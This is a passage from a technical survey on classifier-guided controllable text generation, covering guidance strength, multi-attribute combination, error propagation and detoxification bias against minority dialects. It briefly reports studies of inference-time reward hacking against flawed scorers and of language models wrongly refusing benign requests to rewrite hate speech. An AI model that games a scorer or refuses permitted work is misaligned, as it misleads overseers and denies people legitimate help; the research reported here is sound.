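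|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate BERT classifier | Output probabilities | Nothing, if a suitable classifier exists | One classifier run per candidate | Slow on long texts, and often untrained on unfinished ones |
| Low-rank RAD | Output scores and the same tokens | A small language model | One run of the small model per token | Can't learn rules that need a higher rank |
| Probe with candidate embeddings | Hidden states and embeddings | A small network | One small batch per token | Developed for factual accuracy, not style or emotion |
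| DIRECTOR, core frozen | Final hidden states | One output layer | Little more than the generator alone | Weaker control when the attribute is hard to read from the final layer |
| DIRECTOR, trained jointly | All weights | The whole generator and one output layer | Little more than the generator alone | α = 0 doesn't restore the original generator |
| PPLM | Stored keys and values, and gradients | A tiny classifier or a word list | 3 to 10 gradient steps per token | Very slow, and less fluent without reranking |
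| Concept code optimised against its heads | All layers | Encoder, heads, injector and LoRA weights | About 50 small steps per request | Produces unusable text unless a penalty keeps the code close to the training codes |

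## Setting the strength and combining several attributes

The right guidance strength α depends on the classifier, the generator and the prompts, so a developer has to find it by testing. With several attributes, each needs its own α, and the classifiers can interfere with one another.

### What α means

With perfect forecasts, α = 1 samples from the generator's own distribution over texts, conditioned on the attribute. To interpret higher values, suppose $p(a \mid X)$ is the share of readers who would call the text $X$ joyful. Then $p(a \mid X)^4$ is the probability that four randomly chosen readers would all call it joyful. The weighting favors a text that 90% of readers find joyful over one that 60% find joyful by a factor of 1.5 at α = 1, and 5.1 at α = 4. As α rises, the texts become more obviously joyful, but less varied and less typical of what the generator would write in that context.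 Token-by-token guidance only approximates this weighting when α is above 1, because it forecasts $p(a \mid X)$ and raises the forecast to the power α, whereas exact sampling requires a forecast of $p(a \mid X)^\alpha$.

### Choosing α on held-out prompts

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a test set. Both should include some prompts that make the attribute unlikely.
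2. Generate several texts per tuning prompt at α = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the same sampling settings throughout.
3. Measure attribute success with a judging classifier, and have people rate a sample for fluency and relevance to the prompt.
4. Plot success against fluency and against relevance, and pick a point using a rule written down beforehand.
5. Run the test prompts once, at that α.

Here is an invented result for joy, with 300 texts per row:

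| α | Joyful | Fluency (1–5) | Relevant to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 4.2 | 94% |
| 1 | 41% | 4.2 | 93% |
| 2 | 58% | 4.1 | 92% |
| 4 | 71% | 3.9 | 88% |
| 8 | 76% | 3.1 | 70% |

If the rule is to maximise joy while keeping relevance at 90% or more, the choice is α = 2. It may be worth trying α = 3, but finer steps would be pointless because percentages from 300 texts can easily be off by 5 points. Raising α from 4 to 8 clearly does more harm than good.

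Researchers have also used more mechanical rules to choose the strength. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) fit a straight line to perplexity plotted against attribute success. Among the settings with enough success, they pick the one farthest below the line. In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) raise the strength until an automatic grammar score matches the unguided model's. Neither rule measures relevance to the prompt, so fluent text that has drifted off topic can still pass.

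### Attribute words in the wrong places

A single α applies the same steering strength at every token, including places where no attribute word fits. Gu and colleagues show this by using PPLM to steer continuations of "The potato" toward a military topic. At a strength of 0.03 (PPLM's setting is not an exponent like α), the text was about a popular European vegetable. At 0.06, potato plants came under "a massive attack from the army". At 0.09, the text described the potato as "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon degenerated into "war war for war".

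After "one of the world's first", GPT-2's top candidates included "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", and none was a military term. PPLM still pushed "war" to the top, so the rest of the text had to continue from a nonsensical statement.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, CAT-PAW, multiplies the strength at each step by

$$f = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x_{<i})$$

where $W$ is a list of attribute words and τ is a threshold. The sum is the probability that the unguided generator writes one of these words next. If τ is 0.02 and the sum is 0.001, guidance has a twentieth of its normal strength. If the sum is 0.06, it has three times its normal strength. With this change, the potato became one of the world's first major crops and later a food source for the British navy. "Navy" was already among GPT-2's top candidates at that point.

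The positive-sentiment tests used GPT-2 Medium and two difficult prompts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". At each method's best setting, CAT-PAW raised the average positive score from 52% to 58% for FUDGE, from 53% to 58% for PPLM and from 55% to 60% for GeDi, with almost no change in perplexity. DExperts hardly changed. The word list is a weakness, because "tank" and "company" count as military words even in a text about fish or business. The method also helps little when the generator never gives an attribute word a substantial probability.

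CAT-PAW did worse than ordinary PPLM in a later study, *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026). Lorandi and Belz ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts and averaged the verdicts of three classifiers. CAT-PAW produced the requested sentiment 61.1% of the time, compared with 73.8% for PPLM. The comparison may be unfair to CAT-PAW, since it asked for both positive and negative text and Gu and colleagues had tested only positive. Lorandi and Belz also kept each system's original settings, and DExperts scored 50.4%, which is chance level. Still, the earlier evidence for CAT-PAW was thin because it came from two prompts.

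### Strength that depends on entropy

CAIF skips the classifier at low-entropy steps to save computation. ECO decoding uses entropy to adjust the strength instead. It gives both the generator and the classifier a weight that is higher when their preferences are clearer:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i})^{w_g} \; p(a \mid x_{\le i})^{\alpha w_c}, \qquad w = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + H}$$

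For $w_g$, *H* is the entropy of the generator's distribution over its top candidates. For $w_c$, it is the entropy of a distribution that the program computes from the classifier's scores for the same candidates. If the generator puts almost all its probability on one word (*H* = 0.1) and the classifier scores the candidates almost equally (*H* = 3), the weights are 1.91 and 1.25. In greedy decoding, which Shin and colleagues used, only the ratio of the exponents matters, so the effective strength is 0.65α. With the entropies swapped, it would be 1.53α. The effective strength always stays between half and twice the chosen α.

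ECO's printed formula applies a softmax to values that are already probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this would make both entropies almost constant and the method would have almost no effect, so this step is worth checking against the released code before reimplementing ECO.

Shin and colleagues tested ECO on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and set each method's strength so that all had about the same grammar score. With DialoGPT, a 176-million-parameter chatbot, ECO raised the share of replies with the requested emotion from 77.0% to 81.0% with FUDGE and from 79.9% to 82.8% with DIRECTOR. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and DIRECTOR, the share rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, or three more replies out of 1,286.

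The gains with Llama 2 were larger on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about hotel, train and other bookings. When the program had to control both the emotion and the dialogue act (what a reply does, such as asking a question), emotion accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.8% and dialogue-act accuracy from 23.9% to 28.9%. MultiWOZ has no labels for these attributes, so Shin and colleagues used the judging classifiers to create them. The guiding classifiers may therefore have learned the judging classifiers' errors.

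Their explanation is that words such as prepositions are predictable and should be protected from steering, while nouns and adjectives leave room for it. DialoGPT's average entropy fits this, at 3.0 for prepositions and 5.0 for adjectives. But in the test with two attributes, basing the weights on the generator's entropy alone lowered DIRECTOR's emotion accuracy on DailyDialog from 80.5% to 79.2%, while the full method raised it to 81.2%. The benefit probably comes mostly from giving the classifier more weight when its scores clearly favor some words.

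### Learned schedules in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked text and fills in the words over many steps, in any order, so the guidance strength can vary from step to step. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, trained a small network to choose this strength for LLaDA, a frozen diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They used classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier. It runs the model with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

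The small network chose one of 13 strengths at each of 30 points. It received a reward only for the finished text, based on control, perplexity and, for rewriting tasks, preserved content. Zhou and Van de Cruys then averaged the chosen strengths into one schedule per task.

| Task | Best fixed strength: control | Perplexity | Learned schedule: control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include ten keywords | 71.4% | 61 | 74.6% | 56 |
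| Shorten to a set length | 76.0% | 302 | 92.8% | 206 |
| Rewrite positive as negative | 99.0% | 185 | 99.4% | 145 |
| Rewrite negative as positive | 32.8% | 137 | 40.2% | 110 |

The learned strength rose and then fell for keywords and length, while for sentiment it started high and declined. A declining shape was not enough by itself, since hand-made declining schedules reached only 26% to 27% on the negative-to-positive task, worse than a fixed strength. Some of the improvement may come from rewarding the network for the same measures that appear in the results. I think this is a good reason to test schedules for classifier guidance, but the learned curves may not carry over to a model that generates text from left to right.

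### Adding the scores of several classifiers

For attributes $a_1, \dots, a_K$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a_1, \dots, a_K) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; p(a_1, \dots, a_K \mid x_{\le i})$$

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will have all the attributes. Separate classifiers don't provide it. If the attributes are independent given the text so far, it equals the product of the individual probabilities. Taking logarithms and giving each attribute its own strength, the total score of a candidate is

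$$s(x_i) = \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \log p(a_k \mid x_{\le i})$$

A softmax over these totals gives the guided probabilities.

The independence assumption is stronger than it may seem, because attributes can be correlated given a prefix even if the finished text would determine each of them with certainty. The prefix leaves the rest of the text open, and some attributes tend to occur together in the possible continuations. An exact alternative is $p(a_1 \mid x_{\le i}) \, p(a_2 \mid a_1, x_{\le i})$, which needs a second classifier trained only on texts that have the first attribute.

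Some programs add the classifiers' logits instead of their log-probabilities, which multiplies each candidate's probability by the odds $p/(1-p)$. The difference is large when the text already has the attribute. A candidate that scores 0.99 gains a factor of 1.1 over one that scores 0.90 when the program uses probabilities, and a factor of 11 when it uses odds. A value of α chosen for one version won't suit the other.

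### Counting an exclamation mark twice

Suppose the aim is a joyful, informal message, the prefix is "We got the flat", and the next token is either an exclamation mark or a full stop. In this invented example, the generator gives the exclamation mark a probability of 0.2. After an exclamation mark, 60% of the finished messages are joyful, 60% are informal and 50% are both. After a full stop, 30% are joyful, 30% are informal and 20% are both.

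Multiplying the separate forecasts gives 0.36 for the exclamation mark and 0.09 for the full stop, a ratio of 4. The correct ratio is 0.50 to 0.20, or 2.5. The exclamation mark is evidence for both attributes, but much of that evidence is shared, and multiplying the forecasts counts the shared part twice.

| Guidance | Probability of "!" at α = 1 | At α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Joy only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
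| Joy and informality, multiplied | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Joy and informality, correct joint forecast | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The error has a larger effect at higher strengths, and it recurs at the end of every sentence. A real formality classifier may make the error worse, since classifiers trained on GYAFC can rely on punctuation.

Lowering both strengths reduces the double counting but also weakens the evidence unique to each attribute. Training one classifier to predict the combination is better. *Multi-Attribute Controlled Text Generation with Contrastive-Generator and External-Discriminator* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with a small language model in the style of GeDi. The model compares text with the wanted topic and sentiment against three alternatives, in which the topic, the sentiment or both are wrong. When it guided GPT-2 Medium, 92% of texts were on topic and the average probability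 of the right sentiment was 0.90, at a perplexity of 33. PPLM reached 87% and 0.66, at a perplexity of 81.

The system also gives a bonus to words that resemble the topic word, so the improvement may not come entirely from the joint classifier. And a joint classifier needs texts labelled for every attribute. Four attributes with five options each make 625 combinations, most of which will have few examples or none.

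### Unequal classifiers and conflicting attributes

Adding scores also assumes that the classifiers' probabilities are comparable. An overconfident classifier steers more strongly than a calibrated one at the same α, so it can override the others. If a calibrated joy classifier scores two candidates at 0.6 and 0.4, and an overconfident formality classifier scores them at 0.01 and 0.99, the joy score barely affects the choice. Shin and colleagues cite such differences in scale and calibration as one reason control often weakens when programs combine attributes.

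Each classifier should therefore be calibrated on the generator's own texts before anyone chooses the strengths. Trying every combination of five values for three attributes takes 125 runs. It takes fewer runs to find a good α for each attribute alone, keep the ratios between them and sweep a single multiplier for the whole set. The multiplier will often be below 1, because several classifiers together steer the text more strongly than one does.

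Calibration doesn't help if the attributes rarely occur together. For an angry but polite complaint, one classifier may favour "unacceptable" and the other "grateful", and the text can swing between the two tones. One check is to generate 1,000 unguided drafts and count how many have both attributes. If none do, a better prompt will probably help more than a higher α. If one attribute matters more, such as low toxicity, it can set a fixed limit on which candidates are allowed, and the other can guide the choice among them. *C³TG* (2025) handles conflicts between attributes by revising the text repeatedly. It reports about 3% higher attribute accuracy and 25% lower toxicity, but takes 1.6 times as long as the fastest method it was compared with.

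### DASC

DIRECTOR extends to several attributes by adding one vocabulary-sized classifier head for each. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, reduce this cost with a method called DASC. Each token *v* gets one vector $e(v)$ that all attributes share. For each attribute, a small matrix $W_k$ converts the generator's hidden state *h* into a vector of the same length. The guided score is

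$$s(v) = z(v) + \alpha \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_k h \right) \cdot e(v)$$

where $z(v)$ is the generator's logit. Related words can have similar vectors, so training on "nice" in a happy reply also raises "glad". DIRECTOR would pull "glad" and "sad" equally towards a neutral score. Dividing by *K* keeps the total pressure from growing with the number of attributes, but it doesn't remove double counting.

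Zhang and colleagues controlled the gender style and emotion of replies in Chinese conversations, and whether each reply was a question. Their generator had 116 million parameters, to which DIRECTOR added 211 million and DASC between 16 and 128 million. Both methods gave about 86% of replies the right emotion, compared with 46% without control. The classifiers that judged the replies had also labelled the training data, but two human raters found similar accuracy (88% for DASC and 87% for DIRECTOR). The raters also noticed that the model sometimes expressed gender through stereotypes, such as making a man a soldier.

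Those requested emotions came from the real replies, so they usually suited the conversation. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues requested each of eight emotions in 100 conversations, whether or not it fitted.

| Method | Right emotion | Sensible (1–4) | Interesting (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 43.4% | 3.00 | 1.91 |
| DIRECTOR | 61.9% | 2.27 | 1.62 |
| DASC | 65.4% | 2.82 | 2.08 |

DIRECTOR often produced long, repetitive and illogical replies here. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the training data because it has so many weights. DASC's replies were more sensible than DIRECTOR's but less sensible than CTRL's. DASC can also blend two emotions by switching both on, but Zhang and colleagues show only a few examples of this.

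### Combinations missing from the training data

A developer may have joyful formal texts and sad informal ones, but no joyful informal ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li et al., 2024) introduces the CompMCTG benchmark to test such cases. It uses four collections of reviews with between 8 and 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. In the easiest test, one combination is missing from training. In a harder one, half are missing, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training and testing differ as much as possible. The hardest test keeps only enough combinations in training for each attribute to appear.

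Accuracy here is the average over the attributes. The last three columns are for combinations missing from training.

| Method | Nothing missing | One missing | Half missing | Most missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 40.9% | 40.6% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| FUDGE | 60.1% | 42.1% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 2, five examples in the prompt | 61.5% | 40.8% | 42.1% | 43.0% |
| CTRL | 79.1% | 75.1% | 70.0% | 65.9% |
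| Contrastive prefixes | 84.0% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 57.6% |

CTRL and contrastive prefixes, which train on all the attributes together, did far better than the two classifier-guided methods, PPLM and FUDGE. Average perplexity was also higher for PPLM (328) and FUDGE (202) than for CTRL (52). FUDGE's drop with a single missing combination is surprising because separate classifiers would lose very little training data. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the benchmark implemented FUDGE.

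Zhong and colleagues' own training method, Meta-MCTG, simulates this problem during training. It takes a trial training step on one batch, measures the loss on a second batch that recombines the same attributes, and updates the model using both losses. This improved accuracy on attribute combinations missing from the training data in 94% of cases, by at most 3.6 points. The method works with jointly trained methods such as CTRL, but Zhong and colleagues did not apply it to classifiers that guide decoding.

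In August 2026, Bing and Shao used the benchmark's restaurant reviews in their work on concept bottlenecks. PPLM and FUDGE do no better than chance on these reviews, whether one attribute combination is missing or half of them are. With half missing, the new method, which predicts an average code, reached 59.5% with GPT-2 Medium and 69.5% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The best earlier result was 65.8%, from CTRL with Meta-MCTG on GPT-2 Medium. The new method therefore did worse on the same model, and its lead with Llama may come from the better generator.

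### Getting every attribute right at once

Average accuracy flatters all these methods. If a method gets each of four attributes right 76% of the time, and its errors are independent, only a third of its texts have all four. Lorandi and Belz therefore report how often sentiment and topic are both right:

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
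| Prior CTG, a fine-tuned GPT-2 | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), instructions only | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |

In each row, the share with both attributes right is within two points of the product of the two separate rates, while the average of the two rates is more than 20 points higher. PPLM's result looks better than it should, because its topic controls covered only science and technology, the easiest of the four topics in the single-topic tests. The other two methods also covered world news, sports and business.

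## How classifier errors pass into the text

The guidance rule adds α times the classifier's log score to the generator's log-probability, so any error in the score enters the sum used to choose the next token. The harm depends on α and on whether the other candidates' scores contain the same error.

### From a wrong score to a wrong token

Suppose the correct log scores of two candidates are $s_1$ and $s_2$, but the classifier outputs $s_1 + e_1$ and $s_2 + e_2$. If $p$ is the generator's probability and $q$ the guided one, then

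$$\log\frac{q(v_1)}{q(v_2)} = \log\frac{p(v_1)}{p(v_2)} + \alpha(s_1 - s_2) + \alpha(e_1 - e_2)$$

The last term is the entire effect of the errors. It is zero if $e_1 = e_2$, so a classifier that outputs half the correct probability for every candidate steers exactly as well as a perfect one. If the errors differ, α multiplies the difference.

For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely under the generator and both should score 0.6, but the classifier gives the first 0.8. At α = 1, the odds between them are 0.8 to 0.6, or 1.33 to 1, instead of even. At α = 5, the odds are 1.33⁵, or 4.2 to 1, so the program picks the overrated token over the other 81% of the time.

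*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction for judges that rank complete answers. An error can change which answer ranks first only if it varies between answers, because an offset shared by all answers to a prompt shifts their scores equally. Expected calibration error also counts these shared offsets, which is one reason it is an imperfect guide to steering quality.

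Errors can also build up over a text. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022) shows that when α = 1 and every forecast is within a factor δ of the correct one, the KL divergence between the ideal distribution over texts and the guided one is at most 2 log δ. This limit covers a whole text only if the forecasts are consistent, meaning that the forecast for a prefix equals the average forecast over its possible next tokens, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Without consistency, each token can add up to 2 log δ. With δ = 1.1, the limit is 0.19 for a text of any length if the forecasts are consistent, and 19 for a 100-token text if they are not. These are worst cases, but nothing ensures that a separately trained BERT makes consistent forecasts.

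### How one bad token affects the rest

The chosen token joins the prefix, and both models condition on it at every later step. After "The funeral was wonderful", the generator itself gives cheerful words higher probability, so the text can stay cheerful with little further push from the classifier. Even rare mistakes therefore matter. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being a bad choice, about 63% of 100-token texts contain at least one.

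A false positive can also almost switch guidance off. Suppose the prefix is "What a wonderful" and a joy classifier gives 0.97 if the next word is "day" and 0.95 if it is "mess". Even at α = 5, guidance favours "day" by a factor of only 1.1, so the text can easily continue "mess you have made". With the negative-power formula for toxicity, a false alarm about the prefix weakens guidance just as a toxic prompt does.

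Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, name these cascading errors as the main weakness of methods that alter the output probabilities. In their alternative, a diffusion model first drafts a vector of 768 numbers that summarises the continuation. A simple linear classifier steers this draft while the diffusion model gradually removes noise from it, so later steps can correct small errors from earlier ones. A left-to-right generator then writes the text from the finished draft, with its word probabilities unchanged. To use this method, a developer has to train the diffusion model and fine-tune the generator to use its drafts.

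### Why guidance finds overrated text

Errors that average zero over all candidates don't average zero over the chosen ones. Suppose the errors in the log scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and are unrelated to the correct scores and to the generator's preferences. Guidance gives each candidate an extra weight of $e^{\alpha e}$, which raises the average error among chosen tokens from zero to

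$$\alpha\sigma^2$$

Suppose the errors in the classifier's log scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the decoder multiplies these log scores by a weight α. Decoding then favors tokens that the classifier overrates, and the log score of a chosen token is too high by ασ² on average. With σ = 0.3, this is 0.09 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = 5. At α = 5, the typical chosen token's score is about 1.6 times what it should be, although the errors in the log scores average zero over all candidate tokens.

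Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Because of it, a classifier can be less accurate on guided text than on human-written text. People don't write to get a high score from a particular classifier, so a human-written test set contains texts the classifier misjudges only as often as they occur naturally. A guided generator produces such texts much more often. This may be why a second classifier so often disagreed with the guiding one about the sentiment of the texts Mireshghallah and colleagues generated.

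Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the problem in programs that generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. They proved that, as the number of responses grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The harmful case is when quality rises and then falls while the score keeps rising.

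One experiment used a deliberately flawed scorer. It ranked most of 60,000 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter model perfectly but reversed the order of the top few percent. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, tuning the strength of selection gave about 10% more true quality than always taking the highest-scoring of 50 responses. A more realistic test used small scorers trained on another model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels flipped. In some runs, quality again rose and then fell as selection became stronger. In others, the scorer was so poor that it was best not to select at all.

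Token-by-token guidance of a recent model has the same problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) guided Qwen3-8B by adding a multiple of a reward model's score to each candidate's log-probability. GPT-4 compared 300 guided answers with unguided ones. The results showed no sign of the problem at the lowest strength, 0.5. As the strength rose towards 2, the average reward increased, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge too, but the two measures clearly diverged.

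Khalaf and colleagues' analysis also suggests a way to test whether α is too high. If guidance weighted complete texts by $p(a \mid X)^{\alpha}$, a small increase in α would change average quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and the log score, measured on texts generated at the current α. A developer can therefore have people rate 200 guided texts and correlate the ratings with the guiding classifier's log scores. If the correlation is positive, increasing α should still help, but if it is negative, α is already too high. With 200 texts, correlations between about −0.14 and 0.14 are indistinguishable from zero. The test is also inexact because real guidance only approximates this weighting of complete texts.

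### Matching symptoms to errors

Different classifier errors leave different traces in the text, so the symptoms are a useful first clue to the cause.

| Classifier error | Symptom in guided text | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Joy scores too high for cheerful words and exclamation marks | Stock cheerful words, even in a sad story | Compare word counts with unguided text |
| Topic shortcut | Repeated keywords in a text that is barely about the topic | Hide the keywords and ask people to name the topic |
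| Toxicity false alarms for a group's name or dialect | The group disappears, or the text changes the subject | Count mentions at α = 0 and at the chosen α |
| Toxicity scores too low for implicit abuse | Insults without abusive words | Have people read the texts with the lowest toxicity scores |
| Unfinished negation read as complete | Phrases such as "not bad" disappear | Compare the score with how the generator would really continue |
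| Word piece that looks like an insult | Harmless words that begin with it disappear | Score the whole word |

Guidance can't remove abuse that the classifier misses. Suppose an unguided chatbot replies with an open insult 10% of the time, a veiled insult 10% of the time and something harmless otherwise. The classifier gives open insults a toxicity score $p$ of 0.95 and everything else 0.05. Weighting the replies by $(1-p)^5$ removes nearly all the open insults and raises the share of veiled ones slightly, to 11%. Measured with the same classifier, the chatbot would seem almost free of toxicity.

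### False alarms after detoxification

The most thorough study of these side effects is by a team at DeepMind. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic:

- They trained new versions of it on web pages with low scores from the Perspective API. The strictest version used only the 22% of pages that scored below 0.05.
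- They filtered its output with a BERT classifier, generating up to four drafts and stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. The classifier had an accuracy of 96.8% on held-out comments.
- They steered it with PPLM.

All three methods reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. Without them, 44% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. PPLM lowered this to 25%, strict training to 17%, the BERT filter to 5%, and all three together to 1%. Human raters also found the text less toxic and saw little change in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency with the prompt.

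However, among continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly trained model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

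Part of the rise in the share of false alarms after detoxification is arithmetic and would happen even if detoxification created no new ones. Suppose a classifier flags 300 texts, of which 200 are toxic and 100 are harmless. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic texts but only half of the harmless ones, 10 toxic and 50 harmless texts remain, and the harmless share of flagged texts rises from a third to 83%. Lowering the toxicity score further then mainly removes harmless text, much of it about the groups whose names trigger the classifier.

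Welbl and colleagues found signs of this loss in the trained models by measuring each model's average language-modelling loss on real texts, where lower is better. The original model did almost equally well on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but after detoxification its loss rose more for the female actors. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for texts about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The original model had a higher loss on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 and 4.77), and detoxification widened the gap.

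These loss comparisons are about filtered training data, so they are only indirect evidence about guidance during decoding. A version that filtered finished drafts raised the loss by a similar amount for every group (0.09 to 0.13), but Welbl and colleagues show that this doesn't prove it was fair. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss on a text of *n* tokens by more than −(ln ε)/*n* per token. A filter that threw away 99 out of 100 texts about female actors would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 per token. To find out whether a group has disappeared, a developer should count how often the texts mention it.

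Automatic scores can also exaggerate a problem. With tweets as prompts, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 72% of the prompts in African American English and 59% of those in white-aligned English. Strict training lowered these shares to 22% and 14%. People who rated 100 continuations per model and dialect found no such gap. Their average toxicity ratings for African American English and white-aligned English were 0.11 and 0.10 before the training, and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference, but at least some of the gap in the scores seems to come from Perspective.

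### The effect on minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium with two guided decoding methods, PPLM and GeDi. They also tested picking the least toxic of 10 drafts and fine-tuning on harmless comments. All four methods used labels from Civil Comments.

The first test measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets. The tweets in African American English had counterparts with the same meaning in white-aligned English, so topic can't explain differences between the two dialects. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on a separate set of tweets that mention minority identities. Without GeDi's guidance, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. At the highest guidance strength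 plotted, it was almost 400 times as high.

The error formula explains why the ratio grows so fast. If the guide scores a typical word of African American English *d* log units too low compared with its alternatives, the ratio grows roughly as $e^{\alpha d}$, exponentially in the strength $\alpha$. But the figure of 400 overstates what a reader would notice, because perplexity can become extremely large when a model gives a few words almost no probability. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite on all the tweets.

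Xu and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare the detoxified models' continuations with plain GPT-2's. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality usually fell, and fluency, style and relevance to the topic all fell further for African American English. The largest drop was in relevance, for which raters preferred GeDi only half as often after prompts in African American English as after white-aligned ones. GeDi continued one of the African American English prompts with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

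Xu and colleagues blame biased training labels, which teach a classifier to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity. This is plausible, since all four methods share the labels and show the same pattern. But they leave better labels to future work, so they have not shown that correcting the labels would close the gap. The classifiers were also trained on news comments, not tweets, and that mismatch may be worse for a dialect rare in the comments. Xu and colleagues expect similar side effects from sentiment control, because sentiment datasets are often biased against some racial groups.

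### Evidence from newer models

The closest recent evidence comes from studies of reward models and chatbots, not from repeats of Xu and colleagues' experiment. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, of a kind now often used to guide decoding. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 also scored replies in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American English.

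The translated text is a weakness, because the reward models' low scores may be due more to clumsy translation than to the dialect. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. This isn't a clean test either, because the pairs had no prompts, which reward models normally need. The bias in current guides therefore looks real but less uniform than in the translated data.

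Generators have a similar bias even without guidance. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real tweets. All six tended to prefer standard English continuations, even after text in African American English. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". When the models classified sentiment, they labeled the African American English and standard English versions of the same tweet differently in 15% to 53% of cases. A classifier with the same bias would push such a generator further toward standard English.

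Modern chatbots also produce false alarms without a separate classifier. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models wrongly refused 3% to 32% of requests to rewrite hate speech in harmless language. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusals of toxic prompts vary with the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation of the group named. However, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards simplified its answers to African American English more than the standard version did, so safety training doesn't always increase differences in how a model responds to dialects.

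Toxicity guidance would probably still harm minority dialects in a current generator, but the size of the effect is unknown. A 2021 result with GPT-2 is a poor basis for estimating it because newer models are much better at staying on topic.

### What the remedies can fix

**Calibration** reduces exaggerated differences between scores but can't reverse a wrong ranking. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 turns the first example's scores of 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.55. At α = 5, the overrated token's advantage falls from a factor of 4.2 to 2.6, but correct differences shrink too. The best method also depends on the text. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), temperature scaling helped more with chatbots' responses, while contextual calibration, which corrects for the bias a model shows on an input without content, helped more with users'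 prompts. This is another reason to calibrate on the generator's own output.

**Training on the generator's own samples** can correct the ranking, but only if the samples contain the errors. If an overrated phrase occurs in one unguided text out of 10,000, a set of 5,000 unguided texts has a 61% chance of missing it. It is more efficient to generate texts with guidance, have people label the highest-scoring ones, retrain the classifier and repeat. Even so, Laabid and Garg found that adding their chemistry generator's samples left too few examples of the rare combinations that their classifier had to learn.

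**Ensembles** average the log scores of several classifiers. Suppose each classifier's error has a part with variance $\sigma_s^2$ that all of them share and a part of its own with variance $\sigma_o^2$. With *K* classifiers, the average overrating of chosen tokens becomes

$$\alpha\left(\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_o^2}{K}\right)$$

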